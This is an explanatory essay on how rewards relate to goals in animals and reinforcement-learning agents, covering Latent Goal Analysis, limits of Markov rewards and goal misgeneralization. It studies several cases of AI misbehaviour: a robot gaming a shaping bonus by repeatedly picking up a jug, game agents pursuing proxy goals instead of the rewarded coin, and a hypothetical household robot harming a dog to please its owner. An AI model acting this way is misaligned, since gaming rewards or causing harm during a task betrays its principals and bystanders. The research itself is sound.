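
The thirsty animal gains more from drinking than from eating, although both would help. Once it has enough water, the same drink has a negative reward because it takes the animal past its set point. Juechems and Summerfield point out that for a thirsty animal in a laboratory, the reward calculated in this way matches the volume of liquid it receives, so researchers can treat the liquid itself as the reward. The two stop matching as the animal approaches its set point, but researchers have usually ended the experiment by then.

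An animal might seem able to collect endless rewards by repeatedly becoming thirsty and drinking. The formula prevents this because becoming thirsty has a negative reward. If d₀ is the distance at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances afterwards, adding up all future rewards with a discount of γ gives

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The animal cannot change its starting distance, d₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later distances small. An animal in perfect balance that let its distance rise to 5 and then returned to 0 would receive −5 followed by 5. With γ at 0.9, the second reward counts for only 4.5, so the animal would lose 0.5 overall. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking rewards of this kind is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

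The formula also reproduces the reversal in the salt experiment. Suppose the squirt adds 4 units of salt. For a rat already at its set point, the distance rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. For a rat that is 6 units short, the distance falls from 6 to 2, so the reward is 4. The rat only has to predict what is coming and measure what its body lacks, so it needs no new experience of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies this approach to salt appetite in more detail by adding a measure of bodily imbalance to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

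Restoring balance cannot be the whole explanation. Animals go on eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things simply because they like them. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a rival theory by the psychologist Frederick Toates, in which hunger makes food more pleasant and signs of food more attractive. The animal then pursues food because it is attractive, rather than to get rid of its hunger. Such an animal might well enjoy saccharin just for its sweet taste.

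Set points also seem to reverse the order in Rolf and Asada's account. Rolf and Asada derive goals from rewards, but with a set point the reward comes from the distance to a desired state, which looks very much like a goal. For water and salt, the conflict is mostly about words. A rat does not have to represent the right amount of salt in its blood or decide to aim for it, so the set point can belong to the lower-level system that determines the rat's desires. Natural selection can explain why the set point has the value it does.

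The problem is harder when Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to human ambitions, such as becoming a lawyer. They suggest that people learn set points of this kind and find it rewarding to get closer to them. But if people choose goals for their rewards, and rewards depend on the distance to a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this and say they do not know how people set such goals.

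### Is a designer's reward a teacher again?

A robot did not evolve and has no body chemistry to keep in balance, so someone usually has to write its reward function. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of an engineer who trains a self-driving car by rewarding it for reaching its destination quickly and penalizing it for breaking traffic laws. The designers of LeCun's machine likewise have to decide what its fixed cost module will count as discomfort.

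A designer's reward should also fail the standard that Rolf and Asada applied to teachers, since it too comes from outside the agent. A designer who wires a float to the cup has already decided that a full cup is good, just like one who labels a training example "cup full". Yet Rolf and Asada accept rewards from other people, so coming from outside the agent can't be what makes a teacher's label unsuitable.

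Labels and rewards differ mainly in what the person giving them has to know. Someone who labels examples must name the correct goal in each situation, while someone who gives rewards only has to grade the outcome. Suppose the robot's owner has never thought about what she wants it to do in the evening, but she smiles when she sits down and finds her cup full. If a designer rewarded the robot for her smiles, it could discover the goal by trying things, without the designer knowing about the cup or the owner naming it. However, a smile would identify the goal less precisely than a label.

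Grading an outcome also doesn't require anyone to understand it. A float can do it, and so can the circuits that respond to a rat's need for salt. Evolution could therefore produce the first rewards, even though it could not have been the first teacher. But the robot's float is in the cup only because the designer wanted the cup full, so the robot's goal still came from a person.

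## How can goals be computed from rewards?

The float in the robot's cup provides a number, but a goal is a state to reach. Finding the goal from the number looks trivial if one outcome gets a reward of 1 and every other outcome gets 0. It is harder if rewards take many values and the best action depends on the situation. Rolf and Asada developed Latent Goal Analysis for the general case. The method takes a reward function and looks for goals from which the same rewards could be calculated.

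Engineers usually compute rewards from goals, by picking a target and rewarding the agent for getting close to it. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the reward can be minus the distance to the target, or 1 within a certain distance of it and 0 elsewhere. The theory of bodily needs that Juechems and Summerfield build on also starts from a desired state and derives the reward from the distance to it. Latent Goal Analysis inverts a formula of this kind to compute the goal from the reward.

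### Reward as closeness to a goal

The formula comes from motor control. A robot arm receives a target position, the robot chooses its joint angles, and the hand ends up somewhere. Rolf and Asada write the reward as

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a).

Here c is the context, or what the agent senses before it acts, and a is the action. The goal-detection function h turns the context into a goal, and the self-detection function f turns the action into its outcome. Goals and outcomes are points in the same space, and the double bars stand for the distance between them.

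The other two terms cover anything that depends only on the action (e_a) or only on the context (e_c). An arm with several joints can often put its hand on the same spot in different postures, and e_a can favour the posture that takes the least effort. The term e_c allows for some contexts being better than others, but it is the same for every action, so it never affects which action is best.

Latent Goal Analysis computes goals and outcomes from the rewards an agent receives for many actions in many contexts. Many researchers would expect this to fail, because a reward shows only how good an outcome was, whereas in motor control the agent can see in which direction the outcome missed the goal. But many rewards can be combined to locate goals and outcomes relative to each other, much as a table of distances between towns is enough to draw a map of them, apart from its orientation, although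 no single distance shows where any town is.

### Drawing the map

The calculation starts by describing each context and each action as a list of numbers, ψc and ψa. It then fits a quadratic model to the rewards:

r = ψcᵀ K_cc ψc + 2 ψcᵀ K_ca ψa + ψaᵀ K_aa ψa.

The three tables of coefficients are blocks of one larger table, K. K_cc describes the effect of the context alone, K_aa describes the effect of the action alone, and K_ca describes how the two combine.

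Suppose an animal is either hungry or thirsty, and can take either food or water. It earns 1 for food when hungry or water when thirsty, and 0 otherwise. Let (1, 0) stand for both "hungry" and "food", and (0, 1) for both "thirsty" and "water". The simplest model that fits has zeros in K_cc and K_aa, and

K_ca = ½ × (1 0; 0 1),

which is half the identity matrix. The factor of 2 in the model turns each half into a reward of 1.

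Next, the goal becomes h(c) = Hψc and the outcome f(a) = Mψa, where H and M are tables of numbers still to be found. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

−‖Hψc − Mψa‖² = −‖Hψc‖² + 2(Hψc)·(Mψa) − ‖Mψa‖².

Only the middle part combines context and action, so it has to match the middle part of the reward model. This requires HᵀM = K_ca. The other two parts each depend on only one of them, so the context and action terms can make up any difference. Their coefficients, the residuals, are

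R_c = K_cc + HᵀH and R_a = K_aa + MᵀM.

In the paper, the lower right corner of one matrix contains MᵀH, which appears to be a misprint for MᵀM.

Rolf and Asada find suitable H and M with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs a combination of context features with a combination of action features, and its singular value measures how much it contributes. The animal's table has two patterns, hunger with food and thirst with water, both with a singular value of 0.5. Sharing each value equally between goals and outcomes scales both by its square root, about 0.707. The hungry animal's goal is then at (0.707, 0), the same point as food, and the thirsty animal's goal is at the same point as water.

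Keeping only the patterns with the largest singular values makes the space smaller. The user chooses how many to keep, and keeping too few can lose important ones. For example, if water earned the thirsty animal only 0.2, the singular values would be 0.5 and 0.1. A user who kept one dimension would lose the pattern for thirst, and the reconstructed rewards would give a thirsty animal 0 for both food and water.

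### What fixes the position of a goal

Other positions reproduce the animal's rewards equally well. The equation HᵀM = K_ca determines only the product of Hᵀ and M, so we can move the outcomes out to 1 if we move the goals in to 0.5.

| | Goals and outcomes at 0.707 | Goals at 0.5, outcomes at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance for a match | 0 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance for a mismatch | 1 | 1.25 |
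| Context term | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Action term | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward for a match | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a mismatch | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the hungry animal never quite reaches its goal, even when it eats. With goals at 0.1 and outcomes at 5, the squared distances would be 24.01 for a match and 25.01 for a mismatch, so eating would hardly seem to bring the animal closer to its goal. The animal would still earn the same rewards and have the same reasons to eat and drink.

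Rolf and Asada therefore add their own rule, which is to choose the position with the smallest residuals among all those that fit, so that closeness to the goal accounts for as much of the reward as possible. The residuals add up to 1 in the left-hand column and 1.25 in the right-hand column, and no position gives less than 1. For larger problems, Rolf and Asada know of no formula for the best position, but a computer can find it by improving a guess in small steps.

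The rule does not always place goals where outcomes can reach them. Suppose we subtract 1 from all the animal's rewards, so that a match earns 0 and a mismatch −1. The animal's preferences stay the same, but the rewards do not determine how the quadratic model should divide the −1 between the context and the action. If the model splits it equally, the rule again puts goals and outcomes at 0.707. If the model assigns all of it to the context, the smallest residuals come from goals at 1 and outcomes at 0.5, and the animal again falls short of its goal whenever it eats.

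### Why goals and outcomes need a common space

The animal's rewards depend on where goals and outcomes lie relative to each other. Rotating the whole map leaves every distance the same, but giving only the goals a quarter turn moves the hungry animal's goal onto water, so the map predicts the wrong rewards. An agent therefore cannot work out its goals from rewards first and learn to detect its outcomes later. Rolf and Asada's second proposition about goals is that an agent has to learn goal-detection and self-detection together, in a common frame of reference.

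Engineers do not always represent goals and outcomes in the same space. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes universal value functions, which estimate how well an agent will do for any goal a user gives it. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a third function combines the lists into an estimate. The lists need not describe the same things, because the third function can learn how they relate. According to the survey, giving both networks the same design works particularly well when goals and states already lie in one space, as when a controller has to hold a temperature at a set point. A common space is therefore one way to compare a goal with an outcome, and it is convenient because the comparison can be a simple distance.

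### Recommending the news

Rolf and Asada first tested the method on a problem with external rewards. In this problem, a news website features one article at the top of its page and earns money when visitors click on it. The visitor is the context, the choice of article is the action, and a click is a reward of 1. The goal is something like the visitor's topic of interest, and the outcome is the topic of the article.

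Rolf and Asada used data from the front page of Yahoo on one day in October 2011, covering 1,607,525 events, 49 articles and 116 yes-or-no facts about each visitor. They fitted the quadratic model to the clicks and used it to pick an article for each visitor. They could not test their choices on the live page, so they counted how often a visitor had clicked on the article their method would have shown. If visitors clicked 100 times with 20 articles on offer each time, random choices would agree with about 5 of those clicks, and a method that agreed with 10 would score 2.

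| Method | Dimensions kept | Score (random choice = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Goal Analysis, action term only | 0 | 2.06 |
| Latent Goal Analysis | 5 or more | Above 2.25, rising above 2.3 |
| Bilinear model | 8 or more | Just above 2.15 |

The bilinear model, which was the standard method, also places visitors and articles in a common space, but it multiplies their coordinates entry by entry and adds up the results instead of measuring a distance. Latent Goal Analysis did 5 to 10 percent better with fewer dimensions, which matters to a website that has to choose articles quickly for millions of visitors.

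In the first row of the table, the method has no dimensions and so uses no goals. It shows every visitor the most popular article available, which more than doubles the clicks compared with random choice. Popularity therefore accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement. Adding goals raises the score from 2.06 to about 2.3, an increase of about 12 percent. Rolf and Asada point out that with at least one dimension, their method does equally well without the action term, so the positions of articles can apparently capture their popularity too.

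Rolf and Asada also tried principal component analysis, an unsupervised method that keeps the features on which visitors differ most, whether or not those features affect clicks. This method followed by a quadratic model did worse than Latent Goal Analysis but much better than the standard bilinear method. Some of Latent Goal Analysis's advantage over the bilinear method in the table may therefore come from the quadratic model and not from the goals. They do not mention testing on visits held out from training, so the scores may be too high for new visitors.

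They also could not check what the goals meant, because Yahoo had removed the content of the articles and the meaning of the visitor features. A follow-up, *Latent Goal Analysis for Dimension Reduction in Reinforcement Learning* (2015), returned to web recommendation and again presented the method as a way to compress a problem.

Rolf and Asada say that the positions in the bilinear model are not goals, because its score has no upper limit. An article further out in the right direction always scores higher, so a visitor's interest is never fully met, whereas a distance cannot fall below 0. This matches their definition of a goal as having a point of completion. But the contrast holds only for the distance term. In the example of the hungry and thirsty animal, doubling the bilinear score of a goal and an outcome gives 2 × 0.707 × 0.707 = 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the same rewards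 as before. We can therefore describe the same animal as having either a state to reach or a quantity to increase.

### Learning to reach

The second experiment tested whether goals can emerge when the reward does not describe a task. Rolf and Asada simulated a flat robot arm with three joints and an object moving in front of it. The reward was visual saliency, a measure of how much part of an image stands out. The hand or the object alone has some saliency, but the image has more when they are close together, because both then fit into the robot's field of view.

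The context consisted of six numbers: two coordinates for the object, two for the hand's previous position, and two of random noise. The action was a set of three joint angles. The robot adjusted h, f, e_c and e_a after each movement to predict the reward better, instead of fitting a quadratic model first. The context and action terms shrank slightly at every step, so that the distance accounted for as much of the reward as possible. The rewards lay roughly between 0 and 1, but minus a squared distance can never be positive, so the robot also learned a constant to add.

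Latent Goal Analysis does not choose movements, so the robot used goal babbling to choose them. *Recode*, a tutorial on goal babbling, describes it as exploring by deciding which effect to aim for rather than which movement to make. The robot detected a goal, guessed which joint angles would reach it, and added some random variation. It then used self-detection to estimate where the movement had led. The robot used each joint position and its estimated outcome as a self-made label to improve its movements.

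Rolf and Asada ran five trials of a million samples each. The robot's internal map could be rotated or stretched, so they found the linear conversion that best matched it to real positions. They divided the remaining error by the spread of those positions, which gives 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for a map with no information. The resulting error was about 0.05 for the object, which the robot had come to represent as its goal, and about 0.2 for the hand.

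The map explains 96 percent of the variance in the hand's position, not 80 percent as they write. Their error of 0.2 is a ratio of typical distances, but variance uses squared distances, so the unexplained share is 0.2², or 4 percent. The map of the object leaves 0.25 percent unexplained.

When Rolf and Asada switched off the random variation, the robot first learned to touch the object with some part of its arm, and soon afterwards touched it with its hand every time. It touched nearby objects with the inner part of the hand and distant ones with the outer part. This difference may explain why its map did not match the exact point on the hand that Rolf and Asada had measured.

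The robot formed a separate representation of what it was reaching for, which is more interesting than its learning to touch the object. Touching the object earns the highest reward, so an ordinary reward learner would presumably learn to do it too. To represent the goal separately, the robot had to pick out the object's two coordinates from six numbers and line them up with its hand. This became harder as the robot improved, because its hand was then usually near the object and either position could have been mistaken for the goal.

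The designers still built in much of what the robot needed. A program had already found the hand and the object in the picture and supplied their coordinates. The designers also set the number of dimensions to two, which suits an arm that moves in a plane. The robot first learned to represent the up-and-down direction, so with only one dimension it might have learned how high to reach but not how far to the side.

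### Longer tasks and raw images

Both experiments last a single step, in which the agent senses a context, acts and receives a reward. For longer tasks, such as fetching a jug and then pouring, Rolf and Asada apply the method to a value function instead of a reward, but they do not address how the agent learns that function.

Forward-backward representations connect rewards and goals over many steps. The agent multiplies each state's reward R(s) by its backward representation B(s) and averages the results over its data to get z, the label of a suitable policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a theorem by Touati and Ollivier: if the representation is exact, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward function. In practice the representation is only approximate, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) reports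 that training errors can shift z towards poor policies.

*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) explains that the label for reaching one particular state g is B(g). Rewards and goal states therefore have labels in the same space. If only the full cup earns a reward, the label points to the full cup. If the lit lamp also earns a reward, half as large, the label lies somewhere between the labels for the two states and may not belong to any state. Some rewards therefore define tasks that involve more than reaching one state. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), which introduced the method, notes that training an agent only to reach target states does not teach it to reach the nearest of several, or to reach one while avoiding forbidden states.

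Rewards of this kind also cannot express every aim. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives the example of an agent that faces a single situation and should choose each of two actions equally often. A reward for each action either favours one action or rewards both equally, in which case always choosing the first is as good as alternating. Latent Goal Analysis starts from a reward for each context and action, so it could not recover this aim either.

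*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) removes the need for someone to prepare the inputs. A robot learns to compress raw camera images into short lists of numbers. It then practises reaching goals drawn from the space of these lists, and is rewarded according to the distance between its current list and the goal. Goals and outcomes share this space, but the robot learns it from the statistics of its images, so the space doesn't mark which outcomes are goals. After training, a user could give the robot a picture of either a full cup or an empty one as its goal.

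In *Goal-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisi, Ramstedt and Peters compress descriptions of the state while giving more weight to experiences that led to high rewards. Their method needs no preprocessing of the data. It produces a compact description of what matters for the task, while Latent Goal Analysis also produces a point to aim for.

### Every reward has a goal reading

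Rolf and Asada show that their method can approximate any continuous reward function to any accuracy, given suitable features and enough dimensions. They take this to mean that the method is as general as reinforcement learning. The proof supports their first proposition, that goals describe desires that rewards determine, because it shows that such a description always exists.

Because of the same generality, the description cannot show whether a goal is good or bad. Suppose a fault gave the animal a reward of 1 for water when hungry and for food when thirsty. Latent Goal Analysis would place the hungry animal's goal on water, with the same distances and residuals as before. The animal might starve, but the calculation would not show that anything was wrong. Rolf and Crook describe a household robot that values its owner's happiness and notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys him.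 The robot might adopt a silent dog as its goal and injure or kill the dog. Calculating the goal from the robot's values could reveal this plan in time for someone to stop it, but judging the plan to be bad requires some other standard.

Being able to describe an agent's rewards in terms of a goal also does not show that the agent has goals. The robot with the float earns 1 for a full cup in every situation. One quadratic model of these rewards, with the context written as a constant 1, puts the goal exactly where the full cup is. Another model fits equally well but assigns the whole reward to the action term, leaves K_ca at 0 and contains no goal. An agent could also store a reward for each action in a list and always pick the action with the highest reward. An observer could still describe its behaviour in terms of goals, even though the agent doesn't represent a state to reach.

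Rolf and Crook describe this as the difference between teleological and intentional goals. An observer who explains a robot's behaviour by supposing that it is about to make a cake ascribes a teleological goal to it. The robot has an intentional goal only if it itself represents the cake and uses this representation to steer what it does. The reaching robot has intentional goals, since it used the goals it had detected to choose its movements. Rolf and Crook add that what counts as a new goal is a delicate question, and refer to Rolf and Asada's *What are goals?* (2015).

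Interpreting rewards as goals is more informative when the goals have few dimensions. Even random rewards for Yahoo's visitors and articles could be interpreted this way, but an accurate version would generally need nearly as many dimensions as there were articles (49). The real clicks needed only about five dimensions. The proof guarantees that some set of goals will fit, but the number of dimensions depends on the rewards and shows how much simpler the goals are than the rewards they summarise.

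## How much of a goal does a reward signal determine?

A designer who already has a goal in mind must find a reward that will make an agent pursue it, which is the reverse of Latent Goal Analysis. This can fail because no reward expresses the goal, or because the agent learns to pursue something else even though the reward expresses the goal correctly. In either case, the agent's goals would depend on more than its reward.

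### Can a reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward, that an agent receives. Engineers usually work with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action and its immediate result.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are aims that no Markov reward can express. Its simplest example is an agent that should act differently in two situations. Suppose that mornings and evenings alternate whatever a robot does, and that each time the robot either lights a lamp or fills a cup. Its owner wants it to do one in the morning and the other in the evening, but does not mind which is which.

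Let m(a) be the reward for action a in the morning and e(b) the reward for action b in the evening. If the robot starts in the morning and does the same two things every day, the value of its policy is

V(a, b) = (m(a) + γe(b)) / (1 − γ²).

One part of this sum depends only on the morning and the other only on the evening. It follows that

V(lamp, lamp) + V(cup, cup) = V(lamp, cup) + V(cup, lamp),

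because both sides contain the same four rewards. If both of the policies she likes were worth more than both of the others, the right side would have to be larger than the left. For example, a designer might try a reward of 1 for the lamp in the morning and 1 for the cup in the evening. With γ at 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Morning | Evening | Is the owner happy? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
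| Lamp | Cup | Yes | 10.00 |
| Lamp | Lamp | No | 5.26 |
| Cup | Cup | No | 4.74 |
| Cup | Lamp | Yes | 0.00 |

The reward makes one good policy the best of the four, but it makes the other good policy the worst.

The aim still has no Markov reward if the robot's actions affect which situation comes next. With a Markov reward, an agent can always get from a worse policy to the best one by changing its action in one situation at a time, improving with each change. To get from "lamp, cup" to "cup, lamp", the robot has to pass through a policy that does the same thing twice. If one of the two policies the owner likes were better than the other, this intermediate policy would have to be better than the worse one. If the two were equally good, either action would be best in either situation, so doing the same thing twice would be just as good.

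Abel and colleagues also tested how common such aims are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each kind of small environment and found that in nearly every kind, some sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also found an efficient way to construct a reward whenever one exists. However, even if an aim has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will be used.

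### Rewards that depend on the past

The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the robot's previous action. Suppose the robot earns 1 whenever it changes its action. Both policies the owner likes then earn 1 at every step after the first, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the other two earn nothing.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general recipe. Let u(h) be a number for how good a history h is, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The reward for a further step t is the improvement it makes:

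r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added at the end. When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the value of the whole history minus the value of the empty one. An agent that maximises the total therefore brings about the best history it can.

This recipe may require the agent or its designer to remember everything that has happened, which may be impossible in practice. It also requires someone to know how good each history is before calculating the first reward. A reward obtained this way can express a goal but cannot explain where the goal came from.

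The owner's love of variety is less of a problem for Rolf and Asada than for the reward hypothesis, because they let the agent's goal depend on context. If the context includes what the robot did in the morning, its goal for the evening is an ordinary state of the room. It should aim for a full cup if it lit the lamp, and for a lit lamp if it filled the cup.

### When a reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues also identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they guarantee that there is a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the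 higher expected utility. The fifth, temporal indifference, allows u to be divided into rewards for single steps.

| Condition | What it requires | An aim that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Valuing justice and mercy without being able to compare them |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring the lamp to the cup, the cup to the door and the door to the lamp |
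| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which is better | Filling as many cups as possible while using at most 4 litres of water a day on average |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of injury, however small, for the sake of a full cup |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier step can reduce the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it | Doing something different in the evening from the morning |

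The aim in the third row breaks independence because it limits average water use, even though the aim looks reasonable. Suppose plan A fills 3 cups with 4 litres and plan B fills 5 cups with 6 litres. The robot prefers plan A because plan B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot has a 50 percent chance of doing nothing all day, whichever plan it picks. Plan A then fills 1.5 cups with 2 litres on average, and plan B fills 2.5 cups with 3 litres. Both are within the limit, so the robot prefers plan B.

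Temporal indifference is easier to see as a formula. Let t·A be a step t followed by the future A. The condition is that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may be different for each step. Since γ(t) is never negative, a step cannot turn the better future into the worse one. For the owner who likes variety, the cup is better than the lamp after a morning with the lamp, which requires u(cup) to be greater than u(lamp). After a morning with the cup it is the other way round, so no utility function can satisfy the formula.

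*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a similar condition and then considers agents that care only about where they start and end. For such an agent, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number called its potential. The reward for restoring bodily balance has this form, where the potential is minus the distance from the set points. A reward for filling the cup also has this form if the potential is 1 when the cup is full and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets a reward of 1 for filling the cup and −1 for emptying it.

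Goals in Rolf and Asada's sense, which are states to reach, are therefore among the easiest aims to express as rewards. The harder aims are mostly about how an agent behaves over time, what it must never risk, or how it should weigh things that are difficult to compare.

### Can one number cover everything an agent cares about?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents have several conflicting aims, which a single number cannot always represent. A weighted sum, one common way to combine aims, can rule out sensible compromises.

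Suppose the robot serves two people and can choose between three plans. The first plan is worth 10 to the first person and nothing to the second, the second plan is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 4 to each. If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight w for the first person and 1 − w for the second, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two plans scores at least 5, so the robot never picks the third. A designer could get the robot to pick it by rewarding the smaller of the two people's amounts, which gives scores of 0, 0 and 4. This reward is also a single number, so the objection applies to weighted sums, not to single numbers in general.

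Strict priorities are a stronger objection. Suppose the owner wants the robot to avoid injuring anyone first, and to fill cups only if that makes no difference to safety. If the reward is 1 for a full cup and −1,000 for an injury, the robot will fill the cup whenever the risk of injury is less than about 1 in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers the risk the robot will accept but never brings it to zero. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, no single number can represent an ordering in which one aim always comes first. People may rarely hold such absolute priorities, though. Someone who drives to the shop for milk, for example, accepts a very small risk of hurting somebody on the way.

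Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals must have several separate rewards, because an animal has to react to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. This shows that the body needs several signals, but the brain might still combine them when it chooses what to do. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines hunger and thirst into a single distance, and a similar formula could give pain much more weight. The case for separate rewards is stronger when priorities change, because an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt at once, while an agent that receives only the total has to learn again.

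Completeness raises a different problem, because some outcomes may be hard to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) asks how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang compares such questions to asking whether a stick is greater than a billiard ball, which makes no sense until we say whether we mean length or mass. Having no preference because two things are hard to compare is different from being indifferent. If someone is exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a free coffee to the breakfast should make them prefer the breakfast. If it doesn't, they probably could not compare the two. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to give up on reward, but they want designers to know which aims it rules out.

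Aversion to risk can also require an agent to remember what has happened. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is to maximise its average total minus a penalty for variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent's choice then has to depend on what it received first, much like the robot whose owner likes variety. A Markov reward can produce this behaviour only if the agent's current state includes that first amount.

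### Reward as a notation for preferences

Abel and Ho suggest thinking of a reward function as a kind of sentence, with a form (syntax) and a meaning (semantics). A reward of 7, like a single letter, means nothing by itself. On their view, a reward function's meaning comes from how it ranks policies, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way.

A small change to a reward can change which behaviour it favours. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the jug, to help the robot learn to fill the cup. The robot can now pick up the jug, put it back on the shelf, and pick it up again for another bonus. With γ at 0.9, repeating this forever is worth 2.63, while fetching the jug and filling the cup is worth 1.40, so the bonus gives the robot a reason not to fill the cup.

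Abel and Ho describe a result from 1999 that shows how to avoid this. The bonus for each step has to be a difference in potential:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 0.5 when the robot holds the jug and 0 otherwise, picking up the jug earns a bonus of 0.45, and either pouring or putting the jug back incurs a penalty of 0.5. The bonus and penalty have no net effect on the discounted total.

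| Bonus | Fetch the jug and pour | Pick up the jug and put it back for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 for picking up the jug | 1.40 | 2.63 |
| Difference in potential | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The first and last rows use different rewards but express the same goal. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who motivates herself by rewarding any improvement on the previous day's time. She also has to penalize herself for getting slower, because otherwise she would earn the most reward by occasionally slowing down and then improving again.

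If reward is a notation, as Abel and Ho hold, the preference seems to come first, whereas Rolf and Asada say that rewards determine desires and goals only describe them. Abel and Ho's view fits a robot well, because its designer already has a preference and writes it down as a reward. Rolf and Asada's view fits a rat's appetite for salt, where the inherited circuits came first and the rat's preferences are a way of describing what those circuits lead it to do.

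### One reward, several possible goals

The robot that learned to fill only red cups had the wrong goal despite a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated mistakes of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. A program keeps generating new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

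During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

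In training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward in every level. The rewards ruled out many other goals, such as staying at the start, but the rewards alone gave no basis for choosing between these two, just as observations alone gave no basis for wanting the cup full or empty. Some other factor led the agent to run to the right, and Langosco and colleagues think that this was probably easier to learn.

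Varying the coin's position in training helps a great deal. When only 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent became much better at going for the coin. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2 percent of its possible reward in training, but this was apparently enough to make a difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a new level.

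Langosco and colleagues found similar mistakes in other games.

- In one maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It continued to rely on location even when the cheese had varied within a small region during training.
- In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training rewards gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.
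- In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

As with the keys, an agent may keep pursuing a goal that comes from values, such as "jug in hand", after that state has stopped being useful. This can happen if its estimate of the state's value doesn't change with the situation.

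What an agent has learned to value may also differ from what it has learned to do. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move in a direction, while the critic learned to value a location. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates could therefore have been wrong.

Even the actor's goal is hard to identify with certainty. An agent that runs to the right might want to go right, or it might be looking for a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests that favoured the first explanation, but identifying a goal from behaviour always requires assumptions, as it does with a human demonstrator. Their formal definition compares how well the agent's behaviour fits pursuing some reward with how well it fits following a fixed rule without a goal. This comparison requires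 them to assume in advance how likely different rewards and rules are.

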